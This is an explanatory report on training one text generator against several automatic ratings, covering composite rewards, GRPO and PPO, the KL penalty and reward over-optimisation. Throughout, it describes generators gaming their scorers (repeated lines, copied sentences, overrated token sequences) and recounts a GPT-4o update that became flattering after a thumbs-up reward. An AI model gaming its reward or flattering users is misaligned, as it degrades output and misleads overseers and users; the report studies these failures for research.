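# Training one text generator on several ratings at once: reward over-optimisation and the trade-offs between toxicity, coherence and creativity

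## How one text generator is trained on several ratings at once

A text generator, or language model, is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, attribute such models' general command of language to pre-training, in which a model predicts missing or upcoming words across an enormous quantity of text. Pre-training yields plausible continuations, but a user may want something narrower, such as a rhymed poem about winter that is coherent, slightly surprising and inoffensive. Developers pursue this with a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which they rate texts the model has written and adjust the model so that highly rated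 texts become more likely.

Text generators are usually trained on more than one rating. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT on reward signals from a variety of sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the trained model's behaviour.

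The five criteria that matter most here for creative text are relevance to the prompt, consistency, creativity, form and low toxicity. No published study appears to have trained one generator on exactly these five, so the evidence comes from experiments on two, three or four of them, often under other names. *Creative Data Generation* (2023), a review of automatic writing, describes a generator of classical Chinese poems that Yi and colleagues trained in 2018, before modern chatbots, on separate rewards for fluency, coherence, meaning and overall quality.

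### From ratings to an update

Lambert (2026) describes the classic training sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the pre-trained generator to answer requests by imitating good examples. They then collect human preferences and fit a scoring model to them. Finally, they have the generator write text, score that text and use the scores to update the generator. Before this last step, they usually save a frozen copy of the generator, called the reference model, and the trained version should stay close to it.

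The last step produces more text than people can read, so automatic scorers have to rate it instead. *What to Edit Next* (2026), for example, trains a generator of follow-up suggestions for an image-editing assistant. It samples eight sets of suggestions for each of 98,000 conversations, or 784,000 sets in a single pass. The score for one criterion is called a component reward. It can come from a learned reward model, a classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a rule written in code.

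A learned reward model is trained on comparisons in which annotators see two texts for the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the model's scores until they predict those choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one text to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A one-point lead gives a text a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. In *RLMR*, a study of creative writing at Tencent, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to 200,000 labelled pairs.

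The next step combines the component rewards into one number, because the standard training methods accept only one. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies each component reward by a weight and adds the results to produce the composite reward. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, combines a score for resemblance to a chosen author, a score for narrative quality and a check that the story meets basic completion requirements, with the largest weight on resemblance. The developer has to choose the weights, since the mathematics does not determine them.

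A scorer's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. If one scorer runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the first will dominate unless the developer rescales them. *What to Edit Next* therefore standardises each of its five rewards separately before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) argues for the same order because adding first can make the training method treat quite different combinations of scores as identical.

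Two methods then use the composite reward to update the generator. Both rely on the advantage, which is how far a text's reward is above or below the expected reward. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that text, and a negative one lowers it. The methods differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network alongside the generator, the value model, which estimates at each token how high the final reward will be. PPO also limits the size of each update, because one batch of scores is weak evidence for a large change. With a limit of 20 per cent, if a token had a probability of 0.10 before the update, PPO stops pushing it up once it passes 0.12. In *Generate and Revise*, Zugarini, Pasqualini and colleagues (2021) applied PPO to a system that drafts a poem and then revises it repeatedly.

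Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dispenses with the value model. The generator writes several texts for the same prompt, and the group itself sets the expectation. If $G$ texts receive composite rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, the advantage of text $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. The method keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates. Lambert gives two reasons for its appeal: it saves the memory that a second network would occupy, and it avoids the awkward business of training one. Most of the recent multi-reward studies use it.

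Lambert also notes that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a text. This has large consequences for multi-criteria training, because the five scores are combined into one number before the update. If a poem contains a superb image and a gratuitous slur, the update makes both more likely or both less likely. Training can separate them only over many samples, some with just the image and others with just the slur.

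### What the five scorers measure and what they miss

Relevance is the degree to which a text responds to its prompt. The scorer that needs the least compute uses a separate model to turn the prompt and the text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. This measure gives a high score to a poem that repeats the words of the prompt, but may give a low score to an elegy that never mentions death. Other scorers compare subject matter. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries for matching the topics of their source documents and adds a second reward for length. A summary can match those topics and still make false claims about them. A language-model judge can assess more aspects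 of relevance, but it needs more compute and has its own biases, such as a tendency to give higher scores to confident or long prose.

Consistency means that a text does not contradict itself or its prompt and that its parts belong together. Many studies use the related term coherence, mostly for how well one sentence follows from the last. An automatic contradiction check runs a classifier over pairs of sentences to estimate whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The check works for plain statements, but it makes mistakes on metaphor and deliberate paradox, which are common in poems, and it misses contradictions that appear only when three or four sentences are read together. It also does not penalise repetition, since a text that repeats one sentence ten times contains no contradiction. The study of authorial style instead used a small open model, openchat-3.5,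 as a judge to rate coherence, characterisation and readability together. Because the three qualities share one score, readers cannot tell from it which of them a story lacks.

Creativity is the hardest of the five to score. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, use a common definition from psychology, in which a creative text must be both original and good. They measure originality as the text's average embedding distance from a set of ordinary responses to the same prompt. They then multiply that average by a quality score from a reward model, because gibberish is also far from ordinary responses. Odd vocabulary alone can still increase the distance, and because originality is measured only against the chosen set, an idea that is common elsewhere counts as original if the set lacks it.

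The other common way to score creativity is to learn from human preferences. The reward model of Liao and colleagues is meant to capture literary expression, emotional depth and originality, and it learns these from annotators' choices between two texts. Such a model learns to reward any feature that correlates with those choices. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained with a reward for a playful, "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later audited, this reward tended to score answers with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Creature metaphors spread, even into conversations where users had not chosen that personality. Playfulness is not quite the same as creativity, but a reward for either can favour surface features in this way.

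Form covers requirements that a reader could check one by one, such as length, number of lines, metre, rhyme or a prescribed opening letter. A text can satisfy a rule about form without meeting its intent, even though form looks like the safest of the five criteria because code can check most of these requirements exactly. For example, fourteen lines that all end in the same word satisfy a rule that demands fourteen rhyming lines, unless the rule forbids repeating the word. When requirements are too varied for code, developers use a model instead. Liao and colleagues prompt a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to write a checklist for each request and pass the text only if it meets every item.

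The same authors use an example to show why form needs its own reward. A client orders an advertising slogan of at most fifteen words that begins with the letter X. One slogan follows these rules and scores 8.9 for writing quality, while another breaks them and scores 9.0. Training on the writing score alone pushes the generator towards the second slogan, which the client cannot use.

Toxicity is language that readers would find insulting, hateful or threatening. Its scorer is normally a classifier trained on human-labelled comments to output the probability that a reader would object. Developers reverse this number so that higher is better, which makes the component reward a measure of non-toxicity. The classifier has little information beyond the text about who is speaking or why, so a villain's threat in a story or an insult that a victim quotes in testimony can score as badly as a real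 threat or insult. Contempt that is politely worded often goes undetected. In a short poem, a single harsh word can determine the score.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the KL penalty

All five scores are stand-ins for what a developer cares about, which is whether careful readers would think the text is good. No scorer measures that directly. The literature calls the score being optimised the proxy reward and the better measure behind it the gold reward. In experiments, the gold reward is either a set of human ratings or a stronger model that substitutes for human raters. It is too expensive or too slow to obtain for training.

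*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit their scorers, attributes the gap between a text's score and its quality to compression. A scorer reduces a text's many qualities to a single number, so texts that differ greatly to a reader can receive the same score, and training then does not favour the better ones. The survey finds this problem in every kind of scorer. Learned reward models come to favour features that happened to please annotators, such as an authoritative tone. AI judges pass on their blind spots, and rule checkers ignore everything outside the rule.

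Early in training, optimising the proxy reward does little harm, because texts that score higher usually are better. Over-optimisation occurs later, when the generator produces texts unlike anything the scorers were built on and the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. An over-optimised generator scores well on new prompts too, but the proxy reward is a faulty measure of their quality. The symptoms he lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters. Researchers have been measuring the point at which the two rewards diverge since 2022.

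Over-optimisation is usually limited by a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This can be estimated by sampling texts from the trained generator, calculating how many times more probable each one is under the generator than under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. At zero nats the two models behave identically. At one nat the generator's own texts are typically 2.7 times as probable under the generator as under the reference model, and at five nats about 150 times. Because the average is taken over the generator's texts, the penalty is heaviest where the generator favours texts that the reference model would almost never write.

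With the charge included, the goal of training is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $x$ a prompt, $y$ a text that the generator writes for it, $r_k$ the component reward for criterion $k$, $w_k$ its weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many prompts and texts. Training maximises the weighted sum of the rewards minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by $\beta$. A high $\beta$ keeps the generator close to the reference model, and a low one lets it move further away to gain reward. The study of authorial style tried several values of $\beta$ and obtained higher final rewards with smaller values, as expected from the formula. Those were proxy rewards, so the result does not show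 that the stories got better.

### An invented example with three poems

Suppose a user asks a generator for a short rhymed poem about the sea in winter, and it writes three. Poem A is a safe cliché about grey waves. Poem B is vivid and contains one harsh word. Poem C repeats one acceptable line. The figures that follow are invented.

| | Relevance | Consistency | Creativity | Form | Non-toxicity | Sum, equal weights | Sum, creativity doubled |
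|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Poem B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Poem C | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.95 | 4.05 |

With equal weights, the repeated line gets the highest combined score, though most readers would surely rank it last. Each of its high scores is defensible on that scorer's criterion, since the line mentions the winter sea, cannot contradict itself, rhymes perfectly with itself and offends nobody.

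GRPO would treat these three poems as a group. The mean composite reward is 3.85, and the advantages are about +0.5 for A, −1.4 for B and +0.9 for C. The update makes C more likely, A slightly more likely and B much less likely. C scored only 0.05 points out of 5 higher than A, but the method divides by the spread within the group, so small differences among similar scores produce updates as large as big differences would. After thousands of such updates, the generator may write little except repeated lines.

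Doubling the weight on creativity reverses the outcome. B now leads with 4.6, and the advantages become −0.6 for A, +1.4 for B and −0.8 for C. B overtakes C when the creativity weight passes roughly 1.3. Poem A never comes first at any creativity weight, because C beats it below that point and B beats it above. This is hard to see at a glance from the table, and with five weights to set and thousands of prompts, a developer is unlikely to predict what a given choice will favour. Multiplying the scores, as Albalak and colleagues do with theirs, would also put B first.

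The KL penalty can also change which poem scores highest. Suppose the reference model writes poem A once in 20 attempts, B once in 200 and C once in 1,000. A generator that wrote only A would have a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the reference model. The divergence would be 5.3 nats for a generator that wrote only B and 6.9 for one that wrote only C. With equal weights and $\beta$ at 0.05, the totals after subtracting the penalty are 3.75 for A, 3.44 for B and 3.60 for C. The penalty therefore moves A, the cliché, ahead of C, the repeated line, while B, the only poem of the three that might be memorable, comes last.

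On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became conspicuously flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because the update changed several things at once, the effect of the extra reward cannot be isolated. The episode is still consistent with the arithmetic, in which adding a term to the sum reduces the relative weight of all the others.

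Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when training favours something like poem C. Some think the generator has started producing text that no scorer can rate reliably, and that the main safeguard is to keep it close to the reference model. Others blame the way the scores are combined, since a plain sum lets four high scores make up for a creativity score of 0.1. A third group would first fix the individual scorers, such as a consistency check that gives 0.95 to a single line repeated. Others think the criteria conflict, so no one generator can satisfy them all and developers should train several or let users set the balance.

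The same researchers disagree on three narrower questions. The first is whether penalising repetition helps or harms a generator trained this way. The second is whether lowering toxicity reduces coherence, relevance or coverage (the range of people and subjects the generator can still write about). The third is whether there is really a trade-off between creativity, consistency and form.

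## The view that staying close to the starting model is the main safeguard

The argument for the KL penalty is that the scorers are less reliable on text unlike their training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards such text and favours examples that the scorers rate too highly. If this is why the writing gets worse, a developer does not have to work out which of five scorers will fail, or how, because limiting the generator's drift keeps its text close to what all five were trained on.

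Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this effect for a single scorer. They collected the answers that generators wrote during training and separated out those containing a token that, judging by the reward model's training data, would never appear at that point. They paired the answers with ones from the starting model and checked whether the reward model picked the same winner as a stronger gold model. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the answers contained no such token and 58.10% when they did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Answers with such tokens also became more common as training went on.

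Drift from the starting model can also damage abilities that no scorer measures. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned a three-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lambert describes later experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence between the starting and trained models predicted the loss of earlier skills with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. A poem generator with five scorers has many abilities they don't measure, including grammar and knowledge of the world.

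### From melodies to fiction

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied an early form of the method to music. It trained a small network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow composition rules, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and not repeating a note too often. The reward added up the scores for every rule, so the network was in effect trained on several criteria at once. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for departing from it.

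A version trained on the rules alone chose notes to which the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. There were 38 options at each step, so notes picked at random would have averaged about the same. The versions that stayed closer to the frozen copy kept more of what it had learned from real songs, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to almost nothing.

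However, the penalty did not make up for badly balanced rewards. A melody lost 100 points for repeating a note too often but gained only 3 for having a single highest or lowest note. The share of melodies with a single highest note fell in all three versions, from 64.7% to 59.4% in the best of them. In a second experiment, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters. It could earn a high reward by writing the letter N or a long run of Cs, so the researchers added further penalties to the reward.

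*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the same kind of control to chatbots that learned from users' reactions. The KL-controlled models' language stayed plausible while becoming more polite and cheerful, and people rated these models significantly higher than the versions without this control.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, which was large for its time but is very small by current standards. The model continued excerpts from fiction, and annotators picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices, annotators preferred its continuations to the untuned model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. The instructions asked only about style,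 and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty therefore stood in for scorers on two of the five criteria. The researchers also used it to preserve variety and to keep the generator within the range where the reward model is valid.

Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that two runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore chose the distance in advance and let $\beta$ adapt:

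$$e_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here "clip" replaces any value outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 with the nearer limit. With a target of 10 nats, a generator at 9 nats has an error of −0.1, and $\beta$ falls by 1%. At 12 nats or more, $\beta$ rises by 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for happy writing.

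On a second task, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, the penalty did not stop the tuned models from mostly copying whole sentences, which they did 98% of the time for news. Annotators still preferred the news summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases, probably because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The untuned model already copied some of the time, so copying more often did not require a large departure from it. The annotators' choices also rewarded copying, so the high scores were not reward-model errors on unfamiliar text. A limit on drift gives little protection when the ratings reward a fault that is already common in the starting model.

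### What a generator under the penalty converges to

The training objective has an exact solution, which shows how the penalty treats several criteria together. Lambert gives the derivation for a single reward, and it carries over directly to a composite one. Take one prompt and write $R(y)=\sum_k w_k r_k(y)$ for the composite reward of text $y$. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

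Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into something to minimise:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their total. Dividing the denominator by $Z$ gives a true distribution, $\pi^*$, and the expression becomes the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\ln Z$. The generator cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible generator is therefore

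$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\prod_k e^{\,w_k r_k(y)/\beta}$$

The second form follows because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each component reward multiplies the text's original probability by its own factor. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a weight of 1, an extra 0.2 on creativity multiplies a text's probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A loss of 0.2 on consistency divides it by the same amount. The two changes cancel, so the overall multiplier is unchanged. The penalty limits how far the generator moves in total, but it does not stop a gain on one criterion from offsetting a loss on another.

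The three invented poems about the winter sea show how strongly the output depends on $\beta$. The reference model wrote poem A, the cliché, fifty times as often as poem C, the repeated line, but C's composite reward was 0.05 higher with equal weights. If these three poems are the only options, the formula gives A about 95% of the output and C about 5% at a $\beta$ of 0.05. At 0.01, C makes up 75%. A and C are equally likely at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.013. Poem B, the vivid one, stays below 1% throughout because it was rarer than A in the reference model and had the lowest composite reward.

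In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a smaller model by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training samples, their generators received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, although longer training closed most of the gap.

### Why adding criteria weakens the penalty

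Only the ratio $R/\beta$ appears in the solution, so doubling the spread of the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their single reward to a variance of 1, so that a given $\beta$ had the same effect whatever the reward's original scale. Adding four more rewards, each also with a variance of 1, changes the spread of the total, and the same $\beta$ then has a different effect.

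If the five rewards are independent, their variances add up to 5, and the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. If they rise and fall together, the standard deviation is 5. A $\beta$ of 0.1 then works like one of 0.045 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The effect on drift is larger still. When the composite reward follows a bell curve under the reference model, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal generator sits at a distance of

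$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the generator moves 2 nats from the starting model under a single reward, 10 under the sum of five independent rewards, and 50 under the sum of five that move together. Conflicting criteria partly cancel in the sum, so they weaken the penalty less. Averaging independent rewards instead of adding them makes the penalty too strong, because the spread of the combined reward falls to 0.45.

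GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread before the update, so the scale of the composite reward no longer matters if the KL penalty is applied separately, as it often is. An adaptive $\beta$ also corrects for scale, because it holds the distance from the starting model fixed. That distance then has to be divided among the criteria. At 10 nats, a single normally distributed reward can rise by about 4.5 standard deviations, while five independent ones with equal weights can rise by only 2 each. The developer has to either let the model move further from its starting point or accept a smaller gain on each criterion.

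### Why one β fits the criteria unequally

Criteria also differ in how far the generator has to move from the reference model to satisfy them. Suppose a share $q$ of the reference model's texts meet some requirement, and the trained generator writes only those, in the same proportions as before. Each of them is now $1/q$ times as probable, so the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is $-\ln q$ for every text. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, so it is also $-\ln q$ nats. This is the smallest divergence possible for a generator that always meets the requirement.

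If 5% of the reference model's texts are toxic, $q$ is 0.95, and removing them all requires a KL divergence of 0.05 nats. Always writing in a verse form that 1% of its texts follow requires 4.6 nats, about ninety times as much, and a form found in one text in a million requires 13.8. When two requirements are independent, their divergences add, so non-toxic verse in the 1% form requires about 4.65 nats, nearly all of it for the form.

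This makes it hard to find one $\beta$ that suits both. If a component reward gives one point to texts that pass and nothing to the rest, the optimal solution multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. A $\beta$ of 0.6 is then low enough to make 99% of texts non-toxic, but only 5% of them would follow the verse form. Getting the form right 99% of the time takes a $\beta$ of about 0.11. At that level, however, a trick that the reference model produces once in 10,000 texts, and that wrongly earns one extra point from any of the five scorers, would appear in almost half the output, compared with about one text in 2,000 at 0.6.

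The developer could leave $\beta$ at 0.6 and raise the weight on form to 5.5. This protects the other criteria, but it gives the same boost to texts that pass the form checker without being proper verse. It is probably safer to change the reference model. If the developer first trains the generator to imitate good examples until half its texts follow the form, then uses that version as the reference, the remaining KL divergence is 0.7 nats. All these figures assume an exact KL, but training code estimates it from samples, and the estimates can be negative.

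### Measuring the decline in gold reward

This arithmetic doesn't show how far the generator can move from the starting model before its text begins to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure that distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward came from a reward model with six billion parameters, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised generators from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked both the gold and proxy rewards. The prompts were general instructions, and the generators were optimised for only one reward at a time.

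They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the generator unchanged, draws $n$ texts and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which puts the output at a KL of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ from the reference model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

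In both formulas the gold reward rises from zero to a peak, then falls. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d=a/2b$. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

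Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold reward the generator could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the generator made little difference to where the decline began, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

In these results, distance from the starting model predicted the decline very well, which fits the view that drift is the problem. The results for the KL penalty fit that view much less well. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in PPO, the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same. The penalty made the generator settle closer to the starting model, but stopping training earlier would have had the same effect. At a given KL, runs with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the gap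 between the two widened. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. They warned that the finding might depend heavily on their training settings, and it comes from one family of models.

If the finding holds more widely, the KL penalty is a convenient way to limit how far the generator moves from the starting model, but it shouldn't be expected to make the texts better. The developer still has to measure the gold reward to find where to stop, because the KL at which that reward peaks depends on the quality of the scorer. With five criteria, a single KL value may be past the peak for one scorer and well short of it for another. KL is also a poor guide for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain.

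### When a small distance gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) question the assumption that a generator close to the reference model must be safe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and ask how often the error is very large. Extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential function in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

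The KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because a few enormous errors are enough to raise the average reward. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one text in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A generator that writes such texts 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 5 points of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. If it instead writes texts overrated by more than a million points, it gets the same gain by writing only five of them per million texts, and the KL divergence is less than 0.0001 nats. In the limit, the average reward can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence approaches zero and the texts are no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed reward. They also suspect that an adaptive $\beta$ with a fixed KL target, as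 in the GPT-2 experiments, would tend towards this state if the errors were heavy-tailed.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound. The paper acknowledges that errors are probably not independent in practice. It also notes that the harmful generators are only one of many families that score well, so whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds.

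To see which case applies, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, which had about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. With the larger model, they also scored 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, but the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the divergence from the starting model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely, at least for these two models, but do not prove them.

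Kwa and colleagues study a single reward. When several rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the one with the heaviest tail determines the sum's extreme values, and reducing its weight does not help much. In the example above, cutting the weight to a tenth raises the KL divergence needed for the same 5-point gain only from about 0.04 nats to about 0.06. Four light-tailed scorers therefore don't protect against a fifth with a heavy tail, because the generator can get nearly all its reward from the fifth while the other four scores stay where they started.

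This problem is easy to fix, because it cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit. A toxicity classifier that reports a probability between 0 and 1 already has such a limit. Using the logarithm of the odds instead, as Ziegler and colleagues did with a sentiment classifier, removes the limit, although the tail need not be heavy. Creativity scores from embedding distances or learned reward models need the most attention, and the developer can cap each one before adding it to the other scores. A cap does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, since the repeated line still ranked first among the winter-sea poems even though all their scores lay between 0 and 1.

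### Dropping the penalty or replacing it

Lambert reports that most systems that learn from human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026. The picture is more mixed in work on mathematical reasoning, where a program or a second model can check the final answer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. When they trained the smaller model without a KL penalty, its output lost variety and the reward eventually crashed, whereas the reward rose steadily with the penalty.

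This is the clearest recent result in favour of the penalty, but the collapse was not over-optimisation, because the proxy reward itself fell. The researchers attribute the collapse to their software, which used one program to generate texts and another to compute updates. The two programs assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the difference grew until training broke down. The penalty, with a $\beta$ of only 0.0001, kept that difference small. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the generator every 400 steps, so it was the original model only for the first 400. A penalty of this kind slows the generator's drift from the original model but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

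After the first stage, Tang and colleagues retrained the original model on the shortest correct solutions, with redundant steps removed. They then continued reinforcement learning without the KL penalty, which they argued would restrict exploration. Training remained stable, and the trillion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during the next stage. They changed the length weighting in the loss at the same time, so the effect of removing the penalty can't be isolated. Still, the run shows that a well-prepared model can train for a long time without the penalty when its main reward is hard to exploit. The correctness of a mathematics answer can be checked much more reliably than creativity can be scored, and nothing in these runs suggests that a poem generator could do without the penalty so easily.

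Other researchers still try to limit the damage, but without the KL penalty. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of preserving a model's earlier abilities, including early stopping and penalties on changes to its parameters. All of them reduced the loss of those abilities but sacrificed some reward. The best trade-off usually came from the crudest method, which averages the model's parameters from before and after reinforcement learning. They reached a similar conclusion in a separate comparison with a KL penalty in PPO.

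Dai and colleagues object to the penalty on more basic grounds. They argue that distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to what matters, which is whether the scorer is reliable on a given text. A scorer may be reliable on some texts the starting model would rarely write and unreliable on others close to its usual output. A single limit on distance is then too strict for the first kind of text and too loose for the second.

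Behaviour-supported regularisation instead uses the reward model's training data to limit what the generator can write. The reward model learns from these data both which text people prefer and which tokens tend to come next. During reinforcement learning, any token that the data do not support at that point receives the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their normal value. The generator can therefore move far from the reference model, as long as its text resembles the reward model's training data.

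In the tests, a seven-billion-parameter generator trained against proxy models of three sizes, with a larger model supplying the gold reward. Under the new method, proxy and gold reward rose together at all three sizes, while most of the competing methods, including the KL penalty, led to over-optimisation. The new method also kept improving the gold reward at KL distances where the penalty had already failed. These results are encouraging, but the gold reward was also a model, and its judgements are more consistent than people's. The method also relies on the scorer being right about familiar texts, so it would not have prevented the copied summaries.

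Dai and colleagues leave the case of several rewards to future work, and extending their method to it is not simple. Each learned scorer among the five has its own training data. A toxicity classifier trained on internet comments has little verse in its data, and a rule that counts lines needs no training data. If the generator may produce only text that is well covered by every learned scorer's training data, the permitted range could be very small, and original writing is the most likely to fall outside it.

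## The view that the fault lies in how the rewards are combined

The KL penalty limits how far a generator moves from its starting model, but the direction of the move depends on the composite reward. That reward is usually a weighted sum whose weights the developer fixes before training. Some researchers think the sum itself is at fault. They argue that each scorer is a fair guide to quality over part of its range, and that the text gets worse because training combines the scores in the wrong proportions or keeps raising one score after it has stopped being informative.

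Fixed weights are hard to get right partly because generators learn some criteria much faster than others. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a model to identify cars, aircraft, flowers and pets in photographs. The rewards rose at different speeds and levelled off at different points, and the reward for using the required layout tended to level off early. Weights that suit the model early in training may therefore be wrong later.

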